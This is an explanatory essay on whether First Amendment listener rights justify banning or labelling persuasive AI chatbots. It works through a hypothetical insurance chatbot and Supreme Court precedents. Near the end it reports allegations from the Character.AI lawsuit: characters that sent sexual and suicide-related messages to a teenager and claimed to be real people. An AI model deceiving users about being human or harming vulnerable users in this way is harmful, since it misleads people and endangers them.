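# Listener rights as grounds for limiting persuasive AI systems

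## How American free-speech law treats speakers and listeners

In American constitutional law, listener rights are the claims of people who hear, read or watch speech, as distinct from those of the people who produce it. Both come from the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech" and also binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Courts have developed speakers' rights in great detail but listeners' rights only patchily. *Respecting Listeners’ Autonomy* (2025) reports the conventional wisdom that First Amendment law deals almost exclusively with speakers. The Southern California Law Review's *Editor’s Note* (2025), which introduces a symposium on listeners, adds that recent courts have increasingly turned away from older decisions that explicitly recognised listeners' interests.

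AI systems make the neglected listener side of free-speech law more important, because a chatbot can produce a persuasive message that no human composed. It may then be hard to say who the speaker is, even though there is clearly a listener. Legislators who want to make chatbots identify themselves, or to limit how they persuade, therefore have a reason to ask whether protecting listeners could justify laws that courts would otherwise strike down for violating speakers' rights.

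In a hypothetical case, a chatbot on an insurer's website urges a user to buy a life policy. No employee wrote or read the message. One state bans chatbots from urging people to buy insurance (the ban). Another lets them sell but requires them to say that they are bots (the notice law).

### What a court asks

The First Amendment restrains only the government, a limit lawyers call the state action doctrine. *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* concludes that a listener therefore cannot have First Amendment rights against a private speaker. If the insurer sets up its chatbot to conceal that it is software, the insurer may break a consumer statute, but it violates nobody's constitutional rights. A constitutional case begins only when the state intervenes, as both states do here.

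The court then asks whether the expression is covered, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to it at all. A few historic categories are not covered, and the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct among them. If the insurer used the chatbot to defraud buyers about what the policy pays, the state could punish the fraud with little constitutional difficulty. A speaker whose expression is covered can still lose the case. Whether honest AI output is covered is disputed, but the example assumes for now that it is.

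If the First Amendment covers the speech, the court chooses a level of scrutiny, which determines how important the government's reason for the law must be and how closely the law must fit that reason. *Paxton* restates the three levels.

| Level | When courts use it | What the law needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech for its content | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of achieving it |
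| Intermediate scrutiny | The law is content-neutral, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| Rational-basis review | The law restricts only unprotected speech | Any reasonably conceivable facts that could give it a rational basis |

The level of scrutiny a court applies can strongly affect whether a law survives, as the *Paxton* litigation shows. Texas required commercial websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the sites' material was sexual and harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that Texas could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three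 under intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to use the least restrictive means. Justice Elena Kagan would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech on the basis of its content; "Case closed," she wrote, as Howe reported in *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites* (2025). The majority described strict scrutiny as almost always fatal to a law.

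A law is content-based when it targets speech because of what the speech communicates. The ban on insurance pitches is content-based, since an official has to read the chatbot's words to know whether it has urged a purchase. A cap on how many messages any automated account may send in an hour, whatever they said, would be content-neutral. Courts are even more suspicious of laws that single out one viewpoint. In the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for young people, meaning treatment intended to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The counsellor, Kaley Chiles, offered only talk therapy, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) notes. The justices held by eight votes to one that the ban discriminated against her views. They sent the case back for strict scrutiny, the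 hardest test for a law to pass, with what SCOTUSblog called a strong hint that the ban would fail. The decision is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to limit persuasive AI, because Colorado had also restricted talk meant to change the listener, and its aim of protecting young clients did not exempt the law from strict scrutiny.

Courts review restrictions on commercial speech less strictly. Commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction or is closely tied to one. The Supreme Court brought it under the First Amendment only in 1976, in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, for the sake of the consumers who receive it. Norton (2018) explains in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* that a government may ban commercial speech outright if it is false, misleading or about something illegal, because such speech has no value to listeners. Other restrictions face a form of intermediate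 scrutiny, the *Central Hudson* test. So the ban on insurance pitches, although content-based, would probably not face strict scrutiny. If the same chatbot urged the same user to vote against a public insurance scheme, the message would be political, and a ban on it would almost certainly face strict scrutiny.

The notice law raises a separate problem because it compels speech. In a 2018 case about notices in crisis pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court reasoned that requiring speakers to deliver a particular message changes the content of their speech, which points towards strict scrutiny. The Court kept the more lenient *Zauderer* test for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. An insurer would argue for strict scrutiny and the state for *Zauderer*.

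The form of a lawsuit also affects how much a ruling settles. In a facial challenge, the challenger asks the court to strike down the whole law. In an as-applied challenge, the court decides only whether the state may enforce the law against that challenger. The pornography companies in *Paxton* brought a facial challenge, while Chiles brought an as-applied one before Colorado had enforced its ban against her. A court hearing a facial challenge to the notice law would have to consider every chatbot the law covers, including those presented as human, and it might reject the challenge but leave a particular company free to bring a narrower claim later. Dawood (2025) notes in *First Amendment Governance* that the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws on social media content moderation, on the criteria for facial challenges, though it also gave some guidance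 on the platforms' rights.

Many challengers also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing a law while the case goes on. The judge must predict who will win and weigh the harm that waiting would do. The Texas trial court granted such an order because it thought the challengers "likely to succeed", but the appeals court vacated it. Early victories over technology laws therefore rest partly on predictions and may not last.

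### The listener's right and the listener's interest

Suppose the user in the example wants the chatbot's advice. The ban keeps her from receiving it, and she may have a claim of her own even if the insurer never sues. Such a claim is a listener right, meaning a person's own constitutional claim against the government to receive speech.

The user's position is different under the notice law. The state would defend that law by arguing that people judge a sales pitch better when they know a machine is making it. This benefit to the audience is a listener interest, which the government offers as its reason for regulating speech but the user cannot enforce as a constitutional right. If the state repealed the law, she could not use the First Amendment to make the insurer's chatbot identify itself.

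People often confuse a listener's right with a listener's interest by calling both "listeners' rights". The confusion matters because the two usually support opposite outcomes. The right is a ground for striking laws down, while the interest is a ground for upholding them if they survive whichever level of scrutiny the court has chosen. *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* puts the word "right" in quotation marks when the listener's opponent is a private speaker, on the ground that only "a constitutionally relevant interest" is then at stake.

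Businesses can also invoke the listener's right. The plaintiffs in *Paxton* were mostly companies that sell pornography, and they argued that adults have a right to see it. The Supreme Court agreed, but held that this right doesn't include a right to avoid proving one's age. An insurer could similarly argue that the ban deprives its customers of useful advice. That argument is much weaker against the notice law, which lets users hear the whole pitch.

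Listeners and speakers may also want different things. When a listener wants information a speaker would rather withhold, *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* finds that the speaker generally wins in politics and culture. In commerce, disclosure duties are widespread. McDonald's, for example, has to tell customers how many calories a Big Mac contains. When a speaker wants to talk and the listener wants to be left alone, the article would let the state enforce a refusal the listener has actually made, at least where the speech is addressed to one person or a few. It would not let the state presume a refusal, because officials could then suppress messages they disliked. On that view, a state could penalise the insurer if its chatbot kept trying to sell to a user who had told it to stop. The ban looks much more like the presumption the article rules out, since it decides for every user in advance.

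### Theories that start from the listener

Courts use doctrine to decide which test to apply, but the reasons for protecting speech come from theory, most of which predates conversational AI. Listener-centred theories hold that speech should be protected mainly for the sake of those who hear it. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn gave the classic statement of this view in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948).

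Meiklejohn's model is the New England town meeting, where citizens gather to decide about roads and schools. A moderator makes people wait their turn and keep to the subject, and may throw out someone who persistently breaks the rules. Meiklejohn holds that none of this abridges the freedom of speech. The meeting exists so that the town can vote wisely, and "the minds of the hearers" matter most. If twenty citizens share an argument and one of them has read it aloud, the moderator should stop the other nineteen from reading it again. The moderator may never exclude a proposal because it seems false or dangerous, since the voters would then decide without something they needed to know.

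Meiklejohn did not write about chatbots, so applying his theory to them is inference. Under that theory, a persuasive message that no human composed seems to deserve a hearing if it bears on a public question and adds something to the debate. Ten thousand automated copies of it resemble the nineteen superfluous readings. But Meiklejohn writes that voters need to hear conflicting views if they are "responsibly entertained by anyone", and a chatbot may produce an argument that nobody holds. The theory offers little guidance on the insurance pitch either way, because the town does not vote on whether one user buys a policy.

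The notice law fits more comfortably with Meiklejohn's reading of the First Amendment, which allows laws that "enlarge and enrich" the freedom of speech. He counts the flow of accurate information among the things that do so. He also warns that "the manipulation of men is the destruction of self-government", but a legislature could not use that warning to silence a political argument for being too effective, because his moderator enforces order and relevance and never restricts opinion.

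In *Robotica* (2018), Ronald Collins and David Skover argue that a robot's lack of intentions doesn't matter as long as the person receiving its speech finds it meaningful and potentially useful. Norton, a constitutional lawyer, starts from their book and agrees that the First Amendment can cover robotic speech. She observes that most justifications for free speech are about listeners, both those that praise the benefits of expression and those that warn against government control of it. The exception is the justification that values speech as the speaker's own autonomous expression.

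But if robots' speech is protected for the sake of listeners, listeners' needs can also justify regulating it. Norton points to the Russian bots that targeted American voters in 2016, and argues more generally that when speech is plentiful and easy to produce, people with more information and power can exploit those with less. Government, she argues, may protect listeners from "coercion, deception, and discrimination". Her one specific proposal is that it may require truthful disclosure that a message comes from a robot. People use a message's source to judge its credibility, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure duties in election campaigns because voters need to know who is speaking. Norton would therefore uphold the notice law. Her argument supports the ban much less, unless the chatbot deceives or coerces, because an accurate pitch may help someone shopping for insurance.

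This approach is hard to apply because listeners disagree. Norton gives the example of trolling, which some audiences enjoy because it hurts others. Similarly, one user may welcome a persistent chatbot while another may feel pressured by it, and somebody has to decide which of them counts as "the listener". Dawood describes a political version of this disagreement, in which libertarians think audiences do best when the state keeps out, while egalitarians think the state may have to restrict some speech so that audiences hear more than the views of the wealthy. Both camps can appeal to listeners' interests, so that appeal cannot settle the argument between them. Some scholars nonetheless want to base the whole doctrine on those interests. *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* credits James Grimmelmann with a theory that makes them the central focus of First Amendment law.

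### Theories that start from the speaker

A speaker-centred theory protects free speech mainly for the sake of the person who speaks. Judging by the writings of its leading defenders, this theory is not the harder obstacle for the two laws in the example, though one might expect it to be.

C. Edwin Baker (2011), in *Autonomy and Free Speech*, argues that for its laws to be legitimate, a state must treat the people it asks to obey them as having authority over their own lives, so long as they leave others the same authority. Baker calls this formal autonomy, and it includes the right to try to persuade others, even though persuasion can do serious damage. If Alice convinces Betty that Betty is worthless, for example, Baker would still protect Alice's speech, because it works through Betty's mind and leaves her able to reject it. He would not protect threats and manipulative lies, which attack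 the other person's ability to decide.

Baker also argues against protecting commercial speech, for three reasons. Competition forces a firm to pursue profit, so it hardly chooses freely what to say. A company is an artificial entity that society values as a tool, and it has no autonomy to respect. And a seller uses property as power by changing the buyer's options to get something the buyer would otherwise keep, whereas a person asking for a charitable donation seeks agreement about values. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's summary of his theory classes most commercial speech as "not chosen by the speaker".

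Baker did not discuss AI, but the insurer's chatbot appears to fail on every count, and he would presumably allow both the ban and the notice law. Machine authorship is not decisive in itself, because a citizen who asks a chatbot for a leaflet, agrees with it and hands it out is expressing her own convictions. A political message that no person has adopted is a harder case. It has no speaker whose autonomy the state could infringe, so Baker's theory offers little reason to protect it, though he mentions the liberty of audiences when he discusses art and music.

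Seana Shiffrin's *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011) belongs only loosely in this family. Shiffrin, a philosopher and law professor, thinks that speaker-based and listener-based theories each focus on one activity of a person and overlook the person as a whole. She bases her own theory on the thinker, who needs speech to make her mind known to others, to test her beliefs against theirs and to find out what she thinks. She cites research showing that prisoners in solitary confinement, cut off from conversation, lose their grip on reality, and she argues that severe limits on expression lie on the same spectrum. In a footnote, she reports that Baker told her by email that his true sympathies lay with this approach.

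Shiffrin, too, thinks commercial speech and speech by business corporations have a weaker claim to protection, because they do not directly reveal what any individual thinks and market pressure makes their sincerity doubtful. Listeners may still have an interest in such speech when it reports facts about their surroundings, but she adds that its point is sometimes "to manufacture desire". Her theory gives no basic protection to speech that aims to distort or control a listener's reasoning.

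If a chatbot has no mind to reveal, the speaker's side offers no reason to protect its message. But the user is also a thinker, with an interest in getting an accurate quote for a policy and in not having her judgment bent by a pitch designed to bypass it. A truthful bot notice serves both interests. Whether the ban is acceptable would depend on the state's motive, because Shiffrin rejects any regulation whose rationale is inconsistent with valuing the free operation of people's minds. ASU News' *Free speech articles by Weinstein published* summarises a reply in which the constitutional scholar James Weinstein contends that Shiffrin's approach would probably weaken the protection of core political speech.

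Neither Baker's theory nor Shiffrin's gives the insurer much help against a bot notice. Its best arguments come from the courts, which have extended speakers' protections to companies that neither theory was meant to protect. According to a piece in the Southern California Law Review, the Supreme Court is expanding the number of entities that count as speakers. The piece cites *Moody*, where the Court recognised that social media platforms have a right of "editorial discretion". Dawood adds that doctrine typically protects listeners' interests only to the extent that they match speakers' interests. Commercial speech doctrine has also shifted in companies' favour. The Court first protected such speech for the benefit of consumers, but Norton finds that companies increasingly use that protection to attack laws requiring them to tell consumers the truth.

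## The Supreme Court cases on the right to receive speech

Courts protected people who hand out literature before they protected people who only want to read it. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), a Jehovah's Witness challenged an Ohio town's ban on ringing doorbells to distribute leaflets. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the freedom to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Right to Receive Information and Ideas*, scholars generally trace the right to receive speech to that case. But the Witness who won was distributing literature, so it remained unclear whether a reader suing alone could win.

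### Readers who sued the government

In the Supreme Court case *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a reader challenged a law that required the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda". Customs officers examined the mail at ten or eleven screening points, and the Post Office sent a card to the addressee of each item it held. If the addressee did not return the card within 20 days, he lost the item, and officials assumed that he did not want similar mail in future. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, learned in 1963 that the Post Office was holding his copy of the *Peking Review*. He sued instead of returning the card.

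The Court struck the law down without dissent. Justice William Douglas relied on the narrow ground that the government may not make people ask in writing for their own mail. He thought a schoolteacher without tenure would hardly dare to request mail that officials had condemned. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes the case as the first to hold definitively that listeners have First Amendment rights independent of any speaker's.

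Justice William Brennan explained in a concurrence why that independence mattered. The mail came from foreign governments or people acting for them, and he doubted whether the First Amendment protected those senders. Lamont did not have to show that it did, because he was asserting his own right to receive the mail. Without a right to receive publications, Brennan wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

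*Lamont* is therefore a useful precedent for a company opposing limits on its chatbot's output. Even if software has no rights, the user may have a right to hear what it produces, and the maker of a companion chatbot made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The 1962 law also defined propaganda partly by its persuasive purpose, covering material "reasonably adapted to" influence a recipient's political views. Douglas did not decide whether Congress could use that definition, but the case shows how a state's concern about persuasion can lead it to burden the person being persuaded. Users would have a strong claim under *Lamont* if a state made them apply to an official before the insurer's chatbot could advise them. An on-screen bot notice differs because it withholds no speech and does not make users request anything.

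*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) extended the listener's right to material that its supplier had no right to sell. Georgia had convicted Robert Stanley of possessing obscene films that police found in his home. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that the Constitution protects receiving information and ideas "regardless of their social worth", and that this right is stronger in a person's own home. Georgia had argued that such films might lead people to commit sexual violence. The Court found little evidence for this, and rejected any state power to control "the moral content of a person's thoughts".

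That reasoning does not help a legislature that wants to restrict a chatbot because of what it may do to users' minds. But Stanley's victory did not protect the people who sold such films, since the state kept broad power to regulate the distribution of obscenity, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes in *Stanley v. Georgia*. By analogy, someone who runs a language model on a home computer could invoke the case more easily than a company that offers one to the public.

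The Court can also recognize listeners' right to receive speech and still rule against them. Several American universities invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, to speak in 1969. Immigration law excluded advocates of communism unless the Attorney General granted a waiver, and he refused. Professors who wanted to hear and debate Mandel joined a lawsuit over the refusal. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court agreed that the refusal affected their right to receive ideas, and it did not accept the government's argument that his books were an adequate substitute. But it ruled against them, six to three. Justice Harry Blackmun held that if the executive gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for excluding a foreigner, courts will not weigh that reason against the listeners' interests. Officials' stated reason was that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier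 visit. The result depended on the federal government's unusual power over the country's borders, which a state regulating an American insurer could not claim.

*Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) concerned speech under the government's own control. A school board on Long Island removed nine books from its libraries, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, and students sued. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Right to Receive Information Cases* summarizes the decision in one line as holding that public schools cannot remove books to suppress ideas, but no opinion in the case had a majority. Five justices agreed only that the students should get a trial. Justice Brennan would have ruled for the students if the board had acted mainly to deny them ideas it disliked, and just two colleagues joined the part of his opinion that relied on a right to receive ideas. Chief Justice Warren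 Burger objected in dissent that a right to receive speech does not oblige the government to supply it.

Burger's view has gained support. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), a federal appeals court held that library users cannot use the right to receive information to challenge a public library's removal of books. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Government Speech Doctrine Goes to School* describes how defenders of newer state laws on school libraries also argue that choosing the books is the government's own speech. A listener's claim is much stronger when officials keep her from hearing a willing speaker other than the government.

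### Customers and voters

Pharmacists in Virginia were willing to advertise prescription drug prices, but state law treated doing so as professional misconduct. A drug retailer and one of its pharmacists challenged the law, mostly on constitutional grounds other than free speech, and lost. The next challenge came from a woman who needed medicine every day and from two non-profit organisations. The information mattered to them because prices varied widely. In one part of the state, the same quantity of the antibiotic tetracycline cost $1.20 at one pharmacy and $9.00 at another.

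In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court ruled for the customers. Blackmun wrote that when there is a willing speaker, the First Amendment protects the communication, and so both its source and its recipients. He added that a consumer may care more about prices than about "the day's most urgent political debate".

Virginia also based its defence on listeners' interests, arguing that customers would chase discounts, leave careful pharmacists and end up with worse care. The Court called this approach "highly paternalistic" because it protected people by keeping them ignorant. It said the better course was to assume that people will recognise their own interests if they are well enough informed.

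The same objection applies to the ban on insurance pitches. If the chatbot describes a lawful policy truthfully, the state is suppressing accurate information because it fears what customers will do with it. The state would need another reason for the ban, such as evidence that the chatbot's sales method misleads people. The Court left room for such a law when it said that states may still ensure that commercial information flows "cleanly as well as freely". Blackmun added in a footnote that a state might require warnings or disclaimers to keep an advertisement from deceiving people, which could support the notice law.

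In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court relied on listeners' interests to protect corporate political speech. Massachusetts had made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on a referendum campaign unless the question materially affected their business. The bank and several other companies wanted to oppose a graduated income tax on individuals, a subject the law specifically barred them from spending money on.

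The companies won by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell thought the Court should ask whether the law suppressed speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, not whether corporations have the same free-speech rights as people. He reasoned that speech about a referendum can inform voters whether it comes from a corporation or an individual. No voter had sued, so the Court enforced the companies' claim, but much of its reasoning was about the public. The reference work entry *Listeners' Rights* finds this pattern across the Court's free-speech opinions, where themes about the audience are, "albeit implicitly", more common than themes about the speaker's self-expression.

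An AI company could try to extend Powell's argument to software by saying that if the value of a political message does not depend on its source, it should not matter that a chatbot wrote it. But all of Powell's examples of sources were people or groups of people, and he did not consider a message that nobody had adopted as their own.

Massachusetts had also argued that corporate money would drown out other voices. Powell found no evidence of this in the record, and he trusted voters to judge conflicting arguments, partly by considering who was making them. He therefore accepted, in a footnote, that a state may require political advertising to identify its source. *Bellotti* gives fairly good support for labelling a chatbot's political arguments but little support for limiting them. The footnote was not necessary to the decision, though, and it concerned the advertiser's identity. A bot notice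 may tell readers that a machine wrote a message without telling them who paid for it.

### Why broadcasters had to give way to their audience

The one case in which the Court put the audience's right above the speaker's began in November 1964, when the Pennsylvania station WGCB broadcast a fifteen-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the politician Barry Goldwater. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

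The order applied the "fairness doctrine", under which stations had to cover public issues adequately and reflect opposing views accurately. In 1967 the FCC added more specific rules. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's character during a discussion of a controversial issue had a week to notify the target, provide a script or tape and offer a chance to respond. A station that endorsed a candidate in an editorial had 24 hours to make a similar offer to the other candidates.

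In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld both the order and the rules without a dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that two stations using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so nobody could be heard if everyone broadcast. If 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away, and the ten who succeed have no better constitutional claim to a frequency than the others. White concluded that the government may make a licensee share the frequency and act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the community. He wrote that the right of viewers and listeners was "paramount".

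The broadcasters replied that scarcity was disappearing as technology improved. White answered that new uses for the spectrum had grown just as quickly. He added that even where frequencies were unused, established stations owed much of their advantage, including their audiences' habits, to the government having first chosen them over competitors.

White called the audience's claim a right, but it worked as a listener interest. No audience member had sued, and Cook wanted to speak. The FCC justified regulating the station by the public's "collective right" to a well-functioning medium. A few years later, in *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Court let the FCC decline to require stations to sell advertising time for political messages, partly because those who could afford the time might monopolise it. The audience's paramount right therefore did not give anybody a general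 claim to airtime.

*Red Lion* was narrower than its best-known sentence suggests. White noted that the FCC had not stopped the station from broadcasting its own views, censored a programme or let the government's view dominate the airwaves. Any of these would have raised "more serious First Amendment issues". He also dismissed as speculative the fear that stations would avoid controversial subjects so that they would not have to give free replies, but said the Court could reconsider if experience showed that they did. The FCC later decided that the fairness doctrine did have this effect, and stopped enforcing it in 1987.

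| Case | The audience | Whose claim the Court considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lamont* (1965) | People receiving foreign mail | The recipients' own right | Law struck down |
| *Red Lion* (1969) | Radio and television audiences | The public's collective right, as the FCC's reason for regulating | Rules upheld |
| *Stanley* (1969) | A man with films at home | His own right | Conviction overturned |
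| *Mandel* (1972) | Professors | Their own right, which the Court recognised but did not enforce | Exclusion upheld |
| *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976) | Buyers of medicine | The buyers' own right | Law struck down |
| *Bellotti* (1978) | Voters | The companies' right, partly for the voters' benefit | Law struck down |
| *Pico* (1982) | School students | The students' own claim, with no majority on its basis | Sent back for trial |

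*Red Lion* is the only one of these cases in which the audience's right to receive speech helped the government win. The government also won in *Mandel*, but there the professors' right weighed against the exclusion.

### Newspapers and social media feeds

Five years after *Red Lion*, the Court refused to apply the same approach to newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida legislature when the *Miami Herald* criticised him in editorials. Florida law entitled a candidate to a free reply, much as the FCC's rules did on radio. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck the law down.

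According to *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the justices spent six pages on the argument that a right of reply was needed because a few media owners had become powerful enough to manipulate public opinion, and they expressed some sympathy with it. But they held that Florida could not replace an editor's choice of what to print with a government rule. Printing a reply costs money and takes space from other material, so an editor may avoid criticising candidates. White had called much the same danger speculative when broadcasters raised it.

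Burger's opinion did not explain why newspapers and broadcasters should differ. The usual explanation is that frequencies are scarce, so the government must choose who may use them. It does not license newspapers, and printing one does not prevent anybody from printing another. Few people may be able to afford to start a successful newspaper, but this economic scarcity was not enough in *Tornillo*. White had expressly left open whether it would be enough in broadcasting.

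Texas used a version of Florida's argument to defend a 2021 law that prohibited the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting users' posts because of their viewpoint. A federal appeals court accepted that the state had an interest in "protecting a diversity of ideas", which is a listener interest because the supposed beneficiaries are people who read the posts.

In *Moody*, Justice Kagan rejected it for a five-justice majority. She agreed that giving the public access to a wide range of views is a fundamental aim of the First Amendment. But she said the Amendment serves that aim by stopping the government from tilting the debate, and a state may not change what private speakers say to produce a balance it prefers. She did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny because Texas's law would fail both. The state's interest was directly related to suppressing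 expression, so it was "not valid, let alone substantial".

*Moody* left some questions unsettled. The Court sent both cases back on the facial-challenge issue, and Justice Samuel Alito dismissed the discussion of Texas's interest as non-binding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a concurrence whether the analysis would change if an AI tool made the content-moderation choices. Lower courts are still likely to follow Kagan's reasoning because she offered it as guidance for them.

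Kagan also distinguished *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, a 1990s case about federal rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court eventually upheld those rules even though they interfered with the companies' choice of channels. Texas simply wanted a different mix of opinions, whereas the federal government had wanted to keep local broadcasters in business for households without cable and to stop cable companies from using their control of the wires to eliminate competitors.

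### Whether the state can regulate speakers for listeners' benefit

None of these cases supports a general rule that listeners' rights allow the state to regulate speakers for listeners' benefit. Lamont's right to receive his magazine meant that the Post Office could not hold it until he sent back a card, but it did not authorize the Post Office to make the publisher improve the articles.

The Court's reasons for protecting listeners make limits on AI persuasion even harder to defend. The Court trusted customers to compare pharmacists and voters to judge corporate campaigning, and it would not let Georgia protect Stanley from the effects of films he owned. A legislature that limits AI persuasion because people might find it convincing shows the distrust of audiences that the Court rejected in those decisions. If the legislature acts because AI systems favour one side in politics, *Moody*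 is an even more direct obstacle.

Defenders of regulation can answer that the notice law gives people information they need to judge for themselves. The Court's confidence in Virginia's consumers depended on their being well informed, and Powell expected voters to consider the source of an argument. Someone who thinks she is talking to a human adviser, when she is talking to the insurer's software, cannot properly consider the source. *Compelled Commercial Speech and the First Amendment* observes that the Court has occasionally recognised that compelled speech can advance First Amendment interests more than it undermines them.

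This is a good argument for disclosure, but it would not justify every disclosure a legislature might want. Florida could also have said that a candidate's reply would help readers judge an editorial. However, Florida made the newspaper carry an opponent's opinions, whereas a bot notice states a fact about where the message came from. A law that required the insurer's chatbot to add that AI advice is dangerous, or to present the case for a rival's policy, would look much more like the one in *Tornillo*. The footnote in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* also refers to preventing deception, so the state's case is stronger if users do mistake the chatbot for a person.

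The argument gives little support to the ban. A user who learns that she is dealing with software can discount its advice, ask for a human or leave. If the state silences the chatbot instead, she loses both the advice and the chance to judge it, as the customers in Virginia did. The cases therefore support telling people about a persuader much more strongly than limiting what it may say to them.

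### Whether AI has anything like broadcast scarcity

A state that wanted to use *Red Lion* to gain more power over AI speech would need to find some counterpart to the shortage of radio frequencies. Chatbots lack the most obvious one, since one company's chatbot does not interfere with another's and no agency has to divide a fixed number of slots among the companies that want to run them. The Court also refused to treat the internet, through which most people reach chatbots, as a scarce medium in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997).

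The chips, electricity and money needed to train the most capable models are scarce, and only a few companies have enough of them. But this scarcity is economic, and the Court rejected Florida's argument from economic scarcity in *Tornillo*. In *Turner*, the Court declined to extend *Red Lion* to cable television and said that failures in a market for speech do not by themselves justify regulating it. Anyone who uses the cost of AI to justify regulation would have to explain why a chatbot company deserves less protection than a newspaper with no local competitor.

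Human attention is a closer parallel. In a footnote about citizens' band radio, White quoted an appeals court's remark that "if everybody could say anything, many could say nothing". Similarly, automated accounts could send a public consultation so many comments that officials could not find those written by residents. But White also compared broadcasting rules to limits on the volume, hours and locations of loudspeaker trucks, which applied whatever the speaker was saying. The comparison could support a cap on how many messages an automated account may send, but not a rule against messages that are too persuasive, because a private conversation with a chatbot does not keep anyone else from being heard.

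Concentration in the AI industry might still justify laws aimed at competition. If a phone maker allowed only its own AI assistant on its devices, a state could require it to admit rivals and could defend the rule by citing *Turner*. In *Moody*, Kagan mentioned competition laws as one way to protect the public's access to many sources. The state would have to apply such a rule regardless of the viewpoints in the assistants' output, and users could still choose the most persuasive assistant.

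## Whether AI output is protected speech, and whose right protects it

The example of the insurer's chatbot has so far rested on the assumption that the First Amendment covers what the chatbot writes. If a court rejected that assumption, the state would have little trouble defending either the ban or the notice law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept it, at least for the time being, in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had spent months talking to chatbots.

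### The lawsuit against Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations. Judge Anne Conway had to treat them as true because the defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before either side gathered evidence.

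Garcia sued under ordinary injury and consumer law, claiming that the app was a defective product, that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn of the risks, and that it had broken Florida's deceptive trade practices statute. Some of her complaints were about what the characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others were about the app's design. The company did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and it gave the characters human mannerisms, such as writing "uhm" and showing a row of dots as if someone were typing. Many characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people.

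The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred all of these claims. A private lawsuit can raise a constitutional question because a court would be using state law to penalise speech. Much of the defendants' argument was about listeners. In its reply brief, the company invoked "the rights of listeners to receive speech regardless of its source", as Bomboy (2025) reports in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. In its original motion, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company warned that the relief Garcia wanted would "violate the rights of millions of C.AI users". Besides money, Garcia wanted a court order that would have fundamentally altered the chatbots, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

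### How the company could invoke a right it had not established

People who go to court must normally assert their own rights. A court may let them assert someone else's if they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from protecting the right. Judges apply these conditions loosely to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a licensed beer vendor argue that Oklahoma discriminated against young men by barring them from buying weak beer at an age when young women could. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could distribute to its users. She held that the defendants could assert the users' First Amendment rights.

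She then declined to find that those rights were at stake, because the defendants had not convinced her that the output was protected speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that it was protected "at this stage".

The two rulings are consistent because having standing to make an argument does not make the argument right. The beer vendor still had to show that Oklahoma had discriminated against young men. Similarly, Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but that right extends only to what the First Amendment covers, and the company had not persuaded Conway that this includes a chatbot's text.

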